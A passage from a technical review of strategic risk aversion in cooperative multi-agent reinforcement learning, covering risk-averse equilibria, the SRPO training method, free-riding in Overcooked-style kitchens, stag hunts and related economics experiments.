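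| 0.5 | 84% | 28% | 0.22 | 11% | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 71% | 48% | 0.09 | 15% | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| 0.83 | 60% | 60% | 0 | 16% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 65% | 65% | 0 | 12% | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 79% | 79% | 0 | 4% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The two free-riding equilibria merge into the equal one at a τ of about 0.83. Qu and colleagues plot the same merger. Beyond that point the game has a single equilibrium, so agents that reach it lose nothing when they change partners.

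However, equality lowers the players' average payoff with their own partner, from 0.69 to 0.60 as free-riding disappears. That payoff then never rises above 0.64, because two people sharing a one-person job will sometimes both do it and sometimes both leave it. The payoff improves only with new partners, rising from 0.57 to 0.64.

The merger happens because caution makes the players react less strongly to each other. Without risk aversion, a small change by one player near the equal split produced a reply 1.23 times as large, so differences grew. With risk aversion the factor becomes

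$$\frac{q(1-q)/\varepsilon}{1+\tau\,p(1-p)\,q(1-q)/\varepsilon}$$

where $p$ is the probability with which both contribute. It falls to 1.08 at τ = 0.5, reaches 1 at the merger and is 0.80 at τ = 2. The second term in the denominator comes from the way each player's fear depends on its own effort. The more a player contributes, the less it has to fear from an idle partner, and the weaker its reason to contribute still more. That holds back a would-be full-time worker, and the same effect in reverse holds back a would-be free-rider.

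This depends on how risk aversion is defined. The formula used here, which Mazumdar and colleagues call aggregate risk aversion, sets one imagined partner against the player's whole strategy. They also define a version in which each action faces its own imagined partner. In that version, contributing is worth 0.6 however often the player does it, so the holding-back effect disappears and free-riding lasts until τ is about 3.2.

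The τ at which free-riding ends also depends on the units of the payoffs. If every payoff were ten times as large and ε rose to 2 to match, free-riding would end at a τ of 0.083. The threshold of 0.83 therefore can't be applied to a kitchen where a delivery earns 11 points.

### Why some randomness is necessary

A risk-averse player plans for an imagined adversary that makes its partner behave worse, and the KL penalty limits the adversary to exaggerating what the partner sometimes does already. If the partner idles in 12 per cent of rounds, the adversary can make it idle more often. It can't make a partner that never idles start idling, because any chance of idling would carry an infinite penalty.

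Without an entropy bonus, the original free-riding equilibria survive at any finite τ. The real partner contributes with certainty, so the partner the free-rider imagines must also do so, and the free-rider keeps idling.

Small amounts of randomness give results in between. With ε at 0.1, free-riding lasts until τ reaches about 3.9, then ends abruptly. Just before that point, one player still contributes about 99 per cent of the time and the other about 12 per cent. The equal outcome is also stable from a τ of about 2.9, so between 2.9 and 3.9 a pair could reach either outcome, depending on where its training started.

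In *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport*, Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025) criticise the KL divergence because it offers no protection against actions that the partner never takes in equilibrium. They measure the distance between two strategies by how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one into the other. Each player then prepares for the worst partner strategy within a fixed distance.

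In the best-shot game, a player might plan for the possibility that its partner shifts a share $r$ of its probability from contributing to idling. If the partner would otherwise always contribute, idling is then worth $1-r$ to the player and contributing is worth 0.6. Contributing is therefore worth more once $r$ exceeds 0.4, so free-riding ends and both players always contribute, even without an entropy bonus.

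The paper's street-crossing example shows why moderate caution can be better than either none or a lot. A self-driving car approaches a father and daughter who want to cross. In one Nash equilibrium, the car keeps its speed and the family waits, but if the family steps out, the result is disastrous for both sides. If everyone plans for the worst, the car stops and the family waits, so nobody moves. With moderate caution, the car slows down while the family waits. This outcome is not a Nash equilibrium, but it is far safer and delays the car only slightly.

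Lanzetti and colleagues found that in several kinds of games, robustness often raised every player's payoff, an effect they call "coordination via robustification". The best-shot game is a partial exception because the players' average payoff falls when they stop free-riding.

### The free-riding theorem

Qu and colleagues prove that enough risk aversion limits free-riding in a whole class of games. The theorem covers two players who choose once from the same $n$ actions. The shared reward has to stay the same if they swap actions, and they must have the same private costs, risk aversion and entropy weight. Let $c_{\max}$ and $c_{\min}$ be the highest and lowest private costs, and let $\bar v$ be the highest reward minus the lowest, plus $c_{\max}-c_{\min}$. If

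$$\tau>\frac{2(\varepsilon\log n+\bar v)(c_{\max}-c_{\min})^2}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

then no RQE has a degree of free-riding greater than δ.

The proof shows that very cautious players stop caring who their partner is. It begins with the entropy bonus, which keeps every action's probability at or above

$$\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-\bar v/\varepsilon}$$

The KL divergence between an imagined partner and the real one is therefore at most $K=\log n+\bar v/\varepsilon$, and the penalty is at most $K/\tau$.

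A strategy's risk-adjusted payoff is at least its worst possible payoff across all partners, because the adversary incurs a penalty for every deviation from the partner's real strategy. It exceeds that worst payoff by at most $K/\tau$, the largest penalty the adversary could incur by switching to the most damaging behaviour. When τ is large, the two payoffs are nearly equal, and the partner's real strategy hardly matters.

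Each player must then come within $K/\tau$ of maximising its worst-case payoff plus its entropy bonus. The game is symmetric, so both players face this same problem. The entropy bonus also gives the problem a single best answer, a cautious strategy $x^*$, and makes strategies worse the further they are from it. A player that comes within $K/\tau$ of the best value must therefore be within

$$\sqrt{\frac{2K}{\varepsilon\tau}}$$

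of $x^*$, where distance is the sum of the differences in the probabilities of all actions. Two players that are both close to $x^*$ are close to each other, at most twice this distance apart. Similar strategies have similar average costs, which limits δ and gives the bound.

For the best-shot game at ε = 0.2, $\bar v$ is 1.4 and the bound is about $12.3/\delta^2$. The bound requires a τ above 1,230 to rule out a δ above 0.1, although a τ of 0.8 is enough in practice. If τ is below about 77, the bound doesn't exclude even 0.4, the highest δ the game allows.

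The bound is so loose because it allows for the worst case at every step. For example, the proof assumes that a player might take some action only once in 2,000 rounds, whereas the real free-rider contributes in one round out of five. The bound also stays above zero for every finite τ. The result that free-riding disappears completely at a threshold applies to the best-shot game, not to the whole class.

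The proof also departs slightly from the intuition about a partner that might stop working. In the best-shot game, the cautious strategy $x^*$ is to contribute about 95 per cent of the time, but the players become equal already at 60 per cent, because they have stopped overreacting to each other. The theorem relies on a different and much stronger effect, which moves both players towards $x^*$ from wherever they are.

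The theorem guarantees equal effort but not more effort, so $x^*$ may involve little work. Whether caution leads to work or idleness depends on the game. In the best-shot game, it leads to work because a player's own effort can replace its partner's.

Economists studied this dependence well before anyone applied it to trained agents. In *Strategic complements, substitutes, and ambiguity*, Eichberger and Kelsey analysed players who cannot put exact probabilities on what others will do, and showed that this uncertainty may reduce free-riding in donations to a public good. The direction of the effect depends on whether one player's effort makes another's more or less worthwhile.

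### When caution raises effort

Qu and colleagues' other theorem covers a narrower class of games, but it does guarantee that the expected shared reward increases with τ, as long as τ is small enough for the risk-adjusted payoff to be finite. In these games, the shared reward depends only on the players' total effort and falls with the square of that total's distance from an ideal. Each player's private cost rises with the square of their own effort.

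The two robots that push an object to a target are the simplest case. With the target at a distance of 1, each robot's average force at the RQE is

$$m=\frac{1}{3-\tau\varepsilon/2}$$

for τ below $2/\varepsilon$. The table shows the results at ε = 1. Its last three columns leave out the effect of the robots' random variation, which doesn't depend on τ.

| τ | Average force of each robot | Force it expects from the imagined partner | Loss from missing the target | Effort penalty | Payoff |
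|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.056 | 0.056 | −0.111 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.037 | 0.066 | −0.103 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.080 | −0.100 |
| 1.5 | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.006 | 0.099 | −0.105 |
| 1.9 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.000 | 0.119 | −0.119 |

A cautious robot expects its partner to push less than the partner really does, and makes up half of the shortfall it expects. At τ = 1, each robot expects a force of 0.2 from its partner but supplies 0.4 itself, and both are better off because they underestimate each other.

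When τ is above 1, each robot applies more force than 0.4, the value that is best for the pair. The robots still bring the object closer to the target, but the extra effort outweighs the benefit, and above about τ = 1.7 they do worse than robots with no risk aversion. The theorem still holds as the robots' own payoffs fall, because it concerns only the shared reward.

The proof starts by showing that each robot's force follows a bell curve whose width doesn't depend on τ. Risk aversion therefore affects only the average forces. A risk-averse robot chooses its average force as an ordinary robot would if missing the target mattered more to it, by a factor of

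$$w=\frac{1}{1-\tau\varepsilon/2}$$

The robots leave a fraction $1/(1+2w)$ of the distance uncovered, and this fraction shrinks as τ grows. With more players or more dimensions, the same argument works separately for each direction of movement. The theorem excludes equilibria in which the players behave so randomly that everyone's risk-adjusted payoff is minus infinity whatever they do.

The factor $w$ also explains why τ = 1 gives the best result. At τ = 1 and ε = 1, $w$ is 2, so each robot weighs the target as heavily as it would if it counted its partner's benefit as well as its own. Risk aversion has this effect only if someone sets τ to the right value, because nothing in the robots' own objectives would lead them to it.

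Qu and colleagues call both results "free-lunch" theorems, since robustness usually reduces performance. For the robots, the gain is small. At ε = 1, their random variation lowers each robot's payoff by 0.75, and the best choice of τ recovers 0.011 of that. This is a real gain if training requires randomness anyway, but robots that didn't randomise at all would each get a payoff of −0.111, compared with −0.85 for the random, risk-averse pair.

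Making the robots less random (lower ε) and more risk-averse (higher τ) improves the comparison, because their average force depends only on the product of τ and ε. With ε at 0.01 and τ at 100, they still push with an average force of 0.4. Their payoff, including the effect of random variation, is −0.1075, slightly better than robots without randomness or risk aversion can get. If ε is zero, τ has no effect, for the same reason as in the best-shot game.

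Both robots have been equally cautious so far. In a more general version of the theorem, each player has its own τ, and the shared reward rises if either becomes more risk-averse. Suppose ε is 1, one robot has a τ of 1, and the other is not risk-averse. The cautious robot then applies a force of 0.5 and its partner 0.25. They get closer to the target than they would if neither were risk-averse, but the cautious robot's payoff falls from −0.111 to −0.156 while its partner's rises to −0.063. This introduces free-riding, with a δ of 0.09, where there was none without risk aversion.

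## Training risk-averse agents and what it changed

In the best-shot game, a formula gives the worst plausible partner that a risk-averse player has to prepare for. No such formula exists for neural networks playing Overcooked, and a search for the worst partner would have to restart whenever the agent's policy changed. Qu and colleagues avoid the search by training the bad partner alongside the agent, a method they call strategically risk-averse policy optimisation (SRPO).

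### An adversary for each agent

SRPO gives each agent its own adversary, a network that plays the partner's part during training. Training two cooks therefore requires four policies, one for each cook and one for each adversary. Mazumdar and colleagues had already used extra players of this kind to compute equilibria in small games.

Let $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ be the two agents' policies and $\phi_1$ the policy of the first agent's adversary. The first agent maximises

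$$L(\pi_1,\phi_1)+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Ent}(\pi_1)$$

where $L$ is the clipped objective from IPPO and $\mathrm{Ent}$ is the entropy of the agent's policy. The only change from IPPO is that the games behind $L$ are played with the adversary instead of the partner. The adversary maximises

$$-L(\pi_1,\phi_1)-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathrm{KL}(\phi_1,\pi_2)$$

The first term rewards the adversary for lowering the agent's return. The second penalises it for straying from what the real partner would do in the same situation, and a larger τ weakens that penalty.

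In the best-shot game, the adversaries contribute less often than the agents. With ε = 0.2 and τ = 2, both agents end up contributing 65 per cent of the time, but each trains with an adversary that contributes 48 per cent of the time. At τ = 10, the agents contribute 79 per cent of the time and the adversaries about 33 per cent.

A free-rider would face a much harsher adversary than an agent that contributes. Suppose an agent always idles, its partner contributes 99 per cent of the time and τ is 10. The adversary then does best by contributing in fewer than one round in 200, so the agent earns almost nothing until it starts working. If the agent always contributes, the adversary copies the partner.

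The penalty is there because an unrestrained adversary can ruin training in a cooperative game. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes how such agents learn to sabotage the task, which stops them from learning anything else. The paper's remedy is to allow only policies that would be optimal with some possible partner. Idling in the best-shot game meets this condition because it is the best response to a partner who works. A cook that only blocked the pot would presumably fail it. SRPO has no such rule and relies on the real partner's policy to keep the adversary's behaviour plausible.

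### The training loop

Each round of training goes through the same steps for every agent:

1. The agent and its adversary play together for a fixed number of steps.
2. The agent's critic estimates the advantage of each action, as in IPPO.
3. Over several small updates, the agent and the adversary each improve their own objective, and the critic improves its predictions.
4. The new policies become the reference point for clipping in the next round.

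The two real cooks never play together during this loop. Each affects the other only through the KL penalty on the adversary that stands in for it. An SRPO pair's training performance is therefore measured the first time the two agents play together, although each has practised with a distorted version of the other. This makes it less surprising that SRPO agents do about as well with partners from other runs. The scores themselves are more informative than the gap between scores with training partners and new ones, since a method could close that gap by making every pair equally bad.

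Qu and colleagues report that SRPO took about twice as long to train as IPPO for the same number of interactions, because it has an extra policy to update for each agent. When the agents are interchangeable, they can share one policy and one adversary, which removes most of the extra time.

### What the convergence proof covers

Qu and colleagues prove that a simplified version of this procedure converges to an RQE. It applies to one-round games between two players, where all four policies follow exact gradients instead of estimates from sampled play. The proof requires

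$$4\,\varepsilon\,\tau\,p_{\min}>1$$

where $p_{\min}$ is a lower limit on the probability that any of the four policies gives to any action.

None of the reported experiments is known to meet this condition, and most cannot. In Overcooked, ε is 0.1 and τ is 10, so $p_{\min}$ would have to exceed 0.25. But a cook has five actions, so its least likely action has a probability of at most 0.2, even if it acts at random, and the left side of the condition is at most 0.8. In Tag, which also has five actions, the left side is at most 0.08.

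Raising τ seems an easy way to satisfy the condition, but it also lowers $p_{\min}$, because a freer adversary may almost never take some actions. The lower limit in the proof is

$$p_{\min}=\frac{1}{n}\,e^{-S/\varepsilon-\tau S}$$

for $n$ actions and a difference of $S$ between the highest and lowest payoffs. This falls exponentially as τ rises, so beyond a certain point a larger τ makes the condition harder to meet.

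For the best-shot game, $n$ is 2 and $S$ is 1, so the most favourable τ is 1. Even with that τ, the proof works only if the entropy weight ε is above about 2.16, at which point both players choose almost at random. Free-riding in this game has already disappeared by an entropy weight of 0.25, without any risk aversion, so the proof covers only cases with no free-riding left to remove.

SRPO may still converge where the proof does not apply. The best-shot game with ε at 0.2, for example, has a single equilibrium from a τ of about 0.83. Qu and colleagues present the theorem as motivation for the method, and the evidence for SRPO in games with many steps comes from their experiments.

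### Both cooks at work

With τ set to 10, SRPO ended free-riding in the modified kitchen. Its pairs outscored the IPPO pairs even in training, and when Qu and colleagues matched partners from different runs, the SRPO results no longer showed a checkerboard of good and bad pairs. Both methods used the same networks, entropy weight and number of interactions, so the adversary probably caused the difference.

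The higher training score is unsurprising, since two cooks can deliver more onions than one. Qu and colleagues connect it to their theorem that risk aversion raises the shared reward, but the theorem does not cover Overcooked.

They also trained agents with different values of τ while keeping ε at 0.1. When τ was small, the cooks still free-rode and did badly with new partners. Above a threshold, free-riding disappeared, and SRPO kept its advantage over IPPO across several orders of magnitude of τ. This wide range is useful in practice because nobody can know the right τ for a new game in advance.

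Qu and colleagues take this pattern as support for their free-riding theorem, but the sharp threshold is closer to what happens in the best-shot game than to the theorem, where the limit on δ shrinks gradually.

The threshold also fits the explanation that the idle cooks had simply never learned how to help. An adversary that stops delivering would fix this even if the cooks had no reason to guard against an unreliable partner. A cook would no longer receive points for doing nothing, and when it did deliver an onion, it would be easy to link the reward to its own moves. With a small τ, the adversary would keep delivering as the real partner does, and the cook would stay idle.

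A simple experiment could separate the two explanations by training IPPO cooks with a partner that stands still in half of their games and behaves normally in the rest. If free-riding disappeared, practice at working alone would be enough to prevent it, without an adversary or a measure of risk.

The Overcooked kitchen also suits this kind of training because one cook can do the whole job. The agent can therefore still learn the task and earn reward when its partner contributes nothing.

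### New partners and new runners in Tag

In Tag, SRPO chasers scored slightly lower than IPPO chasers in training, but their scores fell much less with new partners and with a new runner. Slightly lower training scores are expected because an IPPO chaser can exploit its partner's exact habits, while an SRPO chaser practises with an adversary that departs from them. Qu and colleagues do not claim that SRPO should raise training scores in Tag, since neither of their theorems applies to it.

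The result with the new runner is harder to explain with strategic risk aversion. The adversary in SRPO plays only the other chaser, so the objective does not prepare a chaser for a different runner.

The improvement is therefore probably a side effect of more varied practice. When one adversary chases badly, the runner can escape along routes it would rarely take between two competent chasers. This variety may also explain part of the improvement with new partners.

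The trends with τ in Tag were similar to those in Overcooked, so the benefit did not depend on a single value of τ. But a larger τ makes an agent more cautious and also gives it more varied practice, and these tests cannot show which mattered.

### Warehouses, Hanabi and debates

Qu and colleagues found the same general pattern in three other settings. In a simulated warehouse, they trained teams of four robots that shared one policy, with an adversary controlling a randomly chosen robot. SRPO matched IPPO with four robots and did much better with ten, where the IPPO robots often collided. In a small version of the card game Hanabi, agents trained by either method lost points with new partners, but SRPO agents lost fewer. In the maths debates, pairs of different language models both reached the right answer 1.7 to 13.8 percentage points more often after SRPO than after IPPO. Individual models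 also did 1.7 to 8.5 points better when paired with a model that had no debate training. Qu and colleagues trained each language model only once with each method, and their confidence intervals cover only repeated tests of the same trained models, so another training run might have given noticeably different results.

### Training with a pool of partners

An older way to prepare agents for new partners is to train them with many different ones. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) introduced one such method, called fictitious co-play. They trained 32 agents separately, each with copies of itself, and saved three versions of each: untrained, halfway to its final score and fully trained. They then froze these 96 partners and trained a new agent to play well with all of them. The partners vary in their conventions because they come from separate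 training runs, and in skill because they were saved at different stages.

The fictitious co-play agents worked much better with new partners because their training had included less skilled ones. Across five standard Overcooked kitchens, they delivered an average of 10.6 soups per game with a program that imitated human players, while agents that had practised only with fully trained partners delivered 4.7. With untrained partners, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0. In a study by Strouse and colleagues, 114 people scored higher with the fictitious co-play agents than with agents trained by the rival methods, and preferred them as partners.

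Qu and colleagues built their pool of 30 frozen partners from ten runs, saving three versions from each. They attribute the resulting agent's free-riding to a lack of variety in the pool, because agents trained with copies of themselves tended to learn similar policies in this kitchen.

In the best-shot game, training with such a pool can lead an agent to idle. Suppose the ten early versions never contribute and the other twenty always do. An agent that can't tell them apart can expect its partner to contribute 67 per cent of the time. It earns 0.67 on average by idling and 0.6 by contributing, so it learns to idle. Two agents trained this way both idle when paired with each other, so they earn nothing.

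Qu and colleagues built the pool in a way that made free-riding partners scarce. In each of the ten runs, a single network played both cooks. A network that always idled would have scored nothing when paired with a copy of itself, so any partner that had learned to do well must have worked as at least one of the two cooks. Their IPPO runs, however, had produced 30 free-riders, which they could have added to the pool. In the best-shot example, if half of the twenty trained partners idled, the agent's partner would contribute only 33 per cent of the time and the agent would do better by working.

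*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) gives another example of a pool with a missing strategy. In a kitchen that accepted onion and tomato soup, the CoMeDi method built a pool in which no partner used tomatoes, and the agents trained with it did poorly with people. A model that generated new partners from this pool improved the results somewhat, but it never produced a tomato strategy either.

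Using a pool of 30 similar partners was therefore a weak test of fictitious co-play. The pool was also a third the size of the original, and the agents lacked the memory that Strouse and colleagues gave theirs.

The choice of test partners also put fictitious co-play at a disadvantage. Qu and colleagues paired agents trained this way with themselves or each other, and such agents do badly in these pairings even when effort isn't penalized. Strouse and colleagues tested theirs with other kinds of partners, which the method prepares them for.

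A fairer test would use a pool of both workers and free-riders, and agents that can remember what their partner has done. Yu and colleagues describe a later version of fictitious co-play that makes the pool more varied by rewarding partners for behaving differently from one another. Any such method would still require more training than SRPO, because all the partners have to finish training before the agent can start.

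### Raising the entropy weight

A simpler remedy is to keep IPPO and reward the agents more for acting randomly. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* reports nearly perfect cross-play in Hanabi with an entropy weight of 0.05, better than any of the specialised methods it was compared with. In standard Overcooked, cross-play could still improve as the weight rose to 0.50, as long as the agents always took their most probable action after training. Earlier Overcooked studies had used weights of at most 0.1.

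The paper explains the effect with a small game in which two players each press one of three buttons. If both press the first or both press the second, they get 2 points. If one presses the first and the other the second, they lose 2. If either presses the third, they get 1.

With little randomness, each training run settles on the first or the second button. Players from different runs then match half the time and score 0 on average. Once the entropy weight passes a threshold between 1.0 and 1.2, every run learns the same policy, which presses the third button most often. Players who always press that button get 1 point with a partner from any run.

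This depends on the game having a good choice that doesn't require an agreement. The paper also gives two games, including the card game Yokai, in which enough entropy makes all runs learn the same policy, but a very bad one.

Qu and colleagues varied the entropy weight in their kitchen and in Tag, but this alone did not make IPPO agents reliable with new partners. One likely reason is that their kitchen, unlike standard Overcooked, penalises random steps and collisions. The effect of the entropy bonus also depends on its size relative to the task reward, so a weight that is large in one game can be negligible in another.

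In Tag, more entropy might make chasers from different training runs more alike, but it would not by itself prepare them for a new runner. A different runner changes the game, and the theoretical result about entropy concerns agents that learn the same game.

The Hanabi comparison may be unfair to IPPO for the opposite reason, that the entropy weight was too low. Qu and colleagues used 0.001, a fiftieth of the 0.05 that had worked well in the earlier paper. The two studies used different networks, and Qu and colleagues used a smaller version of the game, so 0.05 might not be best for both. Still, a better entropy weight might have removed much of SRPO's advantage in Hanabi.

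### A partner that makes mistakes

Another 2026 experiment tested risk-averse agents in Overcooked without training any adversaries. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* introduces RQRE-OVI, which works like NQ-OVI but solves for an RQE instead of a Nash equilibrium at each stage. The paper compares both algorithms and QRE-OVI, which keeps the randomness of an RQE but not its risk aversion.

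The agents played in Cramped Room, a small standard kitchen, with no penalty for moving. The experiment therefore tests how well they cope with an unreliable partner, not whether they free-ride to save effort.

To make a partner unreliable, the experimenters replaced some of its actions with a fixed one, such as moving in one direction. When they replaced 30 per cent of its actions, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60 to 80 per cent of their usual score. The Nash-based agents, the QRE-OVI agents and the less risk-averse RQRE-OVI agents all kept less than 40 per cent, which suggests that adding randomness to an agent's choices is not enough to handle an unreliable partner.

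These percentages are relative to each agent's own score with a normal partner, so a low score with that partner can make an agent look robust. The risk-averse agents scored at least as high as the Nash-based agents with normal partners, so low scores don't explain why they look robust here.

Gessler and colleagues found almost no difference between training and cross-play scores in Cramped Room, so even agents trained in the standard way can easily work with a competent stranger there. The noise experiment instead measures how well agents carry on when a partner often does something useless.

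In the paper's formula, as in SRPO, a τ close to zero means almost no risk aversion. But its description of the experiments treats agents with a low τ as more risk-averse, and the agent it reports as performing best with unfamiliar partners has a τ of 0.01. If larger τ means more risk aversion, the order of these labels has to be reversed: the agents labelled 0.01 were among the more cautious, and those labelled 1.0 were the least cautious.

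The agents' behaviour supports this reading, since those with low labels also chose the safe option in a separate Stag Hunt game. If the experiments had followed the formula instead, the most robust Overcooked agents would have been nearly risk-neutral, and the result would be evidence against risk aversion.

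## Where risk aversion lowers cooperation or wastes effort

A cautious cook can make up for an idle partner only if one cook can do the job alone. Suppose the two-action game gives the reward of 1 only when both players contribute, and contributing still subtracts 0.4 from a player's payoff.

| | Second player contributes | Second player idles |
|---|---|---|
| **First player contributes** | 0.6, 0.6 | −0.4, 0 |
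| **First player idles** | 0, −0.4 | 0, 0 |

A player who guards against an idle partner should now idle too, because idling guarantees a payoff of 0 while contributing alone loses 0.4. Adapting the equations from the best-shot game to these payoffs gives the following stable outcomes at ε = 0.2.

| τ | Each player contributes | Each plans for a partner who contributes | Task succeeds | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
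| 0 | 94% | 94% | 88% | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 91% | 87% | 83% | 0.47 |
| 0.8 | 81% | 70% | 66% | 0.34 |
| 0.83 | 46% | 36% | 21% | 0.03 |
| 2 | 23% | 16% | 5% | −0.04 |
| 10 | 14% | 4% | 2% | −0.04 |
| Very large | 12% | 0% | 1% | −0.03 |

The collapse just above τ = 0.8 is steep because the players' reactions reinforce each other. When one contributes less, the other has less reason to contribute, which gives the first a reason to cut back further.

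δ is zero in every row because neither player can gain by working while the other idles. The free-riding theorem holds for this game, yet at high τ the players get almost nothing done.

Free-riding in the best-shot game ended at a τ of about 0.83, slightly above the point where teamwork collapses in this game. With ε at 0.1 the gap is larger, since free-riding lasts until τ is about 3.9 but teamwork collapses at about 2.8. At these costs, a τ high enough to end free-riding in the best-shot game also makes teamwork collapse in this one.

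SRPO could run into this problem in a kitchen like Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make soup alone. If the adversary stops passing onions, nothing the agent does earns a reward. Qu and colleagues did not test such a kitchen. Their closest test was Hanabi, where a hint is useless unless the partner acts on it. They set τ to 0.01 there, a thousandth of the value they used in Overcooked. They don't explain the choice, so it is only weak evidence that risk aversion does more harm in such games.

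### Substitutes and complements

Economists call efforts strategic substitutes if one player's work makes the other's less worthwhile, and strategic complements if it makes the other's more worthwhile. If the partner contributes with probability $q$, the gain from contributing is

$$0.6-q \ \text{ in the best-shot game}, \qquad q-0.4 \ \text{ when both are needed.}$$

A cautious player acts as if $q$ were lower than it is. That raises the first expression and lowers the second.

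Eichberger and Kelsey showed this pattern in 2002 for a broad class of symmetric games in which each player's effort benefits the others. Uncertainty about other people raises effort when efforts are substitutes and lowers it when they are complements. (Their abstract swaps the two directions, apparently by mistake, since Kelsey's later papers match the version here.) Both effects reverse if effort harms the others, as when competing firms raise their output.

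Le Roux and Kelsey (2015), in *Dragon Slaying with Ambiguity*, calculate how pessimistic players must be before pessimism changes their effort. Pessimistic players give a weight $w$ to the worst thing the partner could do and the remaining weight to what they expect the partner to do. If the payoff lost to effort is a fraction $c$ of the payoff effort can produce, both players work in the best-shot game once $w$ exceeds $c$. In the weakest-link game, both drop to the lowest effort once $w$ exceeds $1-c$.

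With a cost of 0.4, any $w$ between 0.4 and 0.6 would therefore end free-riding in the best-shot game without ruining teamwork in the other game. This range disappears when the cost of effort is at least half of what the effort produces. The KL-based measure had no such range at the two entropy weights above, so the definition of caution matters as well as the amount.

The outcome also depends on whether one or both players are cautious. In the weakest-link game, one very pessimistic player is enough to reduce both players to the lowest effort. In the best-shot game, if only one player is pessimistic, that player does all the work and the other free-rides.

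Le Roux and Kelsey then tested the theory on 181 students in Delhi and Exeter. Each chose an effort between 100 and 150 in both games, at a cost of half the effort. Choosing 100 in the weakest-link game, or 150 in the best-shot game, guaranteed the same payoff whatever the partner did. Among the 60 students matched only with local partners, 65 per cent chose 120 or less in the weakest-link game and 67 per cent chose 130 or more in the best-shot game. Across the whole experiment, 84 cases combined low effort in the weakest-link game with high effort in the best-shot game, and 42 did the reverse.

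The best-shot choices are limited evidence of pessimism. Between 40 and 47 per cent of students chose the maximum effort, but about half would do so in an ordinary Nash equilibrium without pessimism. Everyone also played the weakest-link game first, which may have affected their later choices. Students were no more cautious with foreign partners, whom the experimenters had expected them to find harder to predict.

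Kelsey and Le Roux, in *Strategic ambiguity and decision-making*, again found opposite effects for substitutes and complements. In *The Effect of Ambiguity in Strategic Environments*, Cabrales and colleagues predicted that ambiguity would increase effort. But making a group project's odds of success ambiguous had no average effect on contributions in their sample of 1,500 people in Spain. Their participants, though, were unsure how much effort success required and how likely it was, which differs from being unsure what a partner will do.

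### Hunting hares instead of stags

Trained agents show the same loss of cooperation in a Stag Hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* tested its RQRE-OVI agents in a version played on a nine-by-nine grid, with hares close to the starting points and stags in the corners. Each agent picks up a stag or a hare, and then the two meet to exchange. An agent that brings a hare earns 2 points whatever its partner brings, while an agent that brings a stag earns 4 if its partner also brings one and nothing otherwise.

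The more cautious agents settled on hunting hares and earned a team return of about 20 per game, while the least cautious hunted stags and earned about 60. This reading of which agents were more cautious reverses the printed τ labels, as in the same paper's Overcooked experiment. The behavior of the comparison agents with no risk aversion supports this reading, because they also learned to hunt stags.

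Two stags are worth only twice as much as two hares, so the threefold difference means the cautious pairs also made fewer successful exchanges, even though their prey was nearer.

When the experimenters replaced some of the partner's actions with a fixed one, the stag hunters lost much of their score, while the hare hunters kept most of theirs. But stag pairs started with a much higher score, and would have to lose two thirds of it before they did worse than an undisturbed hare pair. All the results come from a single training run per setting.

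### Cautious learners and noisy partners

*The Price of Paranoia* (Ganguly, Jonnalagadda and colleagues, 2026) studies whether cooperating agents keep cooperating when their partner is erratic. In its example, an agent gets a reward of 5 for hunting a stag with its partner, −5 for hunting one alone and 2 for hunting a hare, whatever the partner does. Hunting a stag has an expected reward of $10q-5$, where $q$ is the probability that the partner also hunts a stag, so it is at least as good as hunting a hare when $q$ is at least 0.7.

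Now let the agent subtract from its average payoff a penalty of $\beta$ times the standard deviation. A hare is certain and incurs no penalty, so the agent is indifferent when

$$10q-5-10\beta\sqrt{q(1-q)}=2$$

With β at 0.1, the partner has to hunt stags 74 per cent of the time, and with β at 0.5, 87 per cent. The measure meant to protect the agent from an unreliable partner makes it give up on a fairly reliable one. Ganguly and colleagues call this the EVaR paradox, after the risk measure they use, entropic value-at-risk. (Their printed formula divides the increase by 10, the difference between the best and worst payoffs, which does not follow from their derivation and makes the effect look far too small.)

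One study compared five attitudes to risk over 200 rounds, with partners whose behaviour was 0, 20 or 40 per cent noise. With 40 per cent noise, the risk-averse agents ended up cooperating only about half the time, while risk-neutral and risk-seeking agents stayed above 90 per cent.

Their remedy, called RATTL, leaves the payoffs alone and changes how strongly the agent learns from them. The agent keeps a running estimate $\hat p$ of how often its partner hunts stags. Whenever it has hunted a stag itself, it multiplies the resulting update by

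$$\frac{1}{1+\beta\,\hat p(1-\hat p)}$$

With β at 1, the factor falls to 0.8 for a completely unpredictable partner.

The rule can protect cooperation for a while. Suppose an agent is used to earning 5, but its partner now hunts stags only 65 per cent of the time. Hunting stags now earns the agent 1.5 on average, which is 3.5 less than it is used to, while hunting hares earns it 3 less, so an ordinary learner shifts towards hares. RATTL shrinks the stag shortfall from 3.5 to about 2.9, which is less than the shortfall of 3 for hares, so the agent stays with stags.

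But this works only while the agent compares its rewards with the higher ones it earned earlier. Once its baseline has dropped to its current rewards, the factor still changes the speed of learning but no longer its direction. RATTL is therefore better suited to a temporary disturbance than to a partner that stays unreliable.

In a longer test of 3,000 rounds, agents with β at 1 hunted stags more than 92 per cent of the time, ordinary PPO agents 63 to 75 per cent, and agents with β at −1 about 10 per cent. Ganguly and colleagues call the last group risk-averse, but in their own theory a negative β means risk-seeking. The 10 per cent figure is therefore weak evidence about risk aversion, and the 200-round comparison is more relevant.

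Hunting stags also may not have been the right choice in the longer test. The opponent drew a new random strategy at every step. If those strategies averaged out to even odds between stag and hare, then at the example payoffs an agent would earn 0 on average from hunting stags and 2 from hunting hares, and continuing to hunt stags would mainly benefit the opponent.

### When one worker is enough

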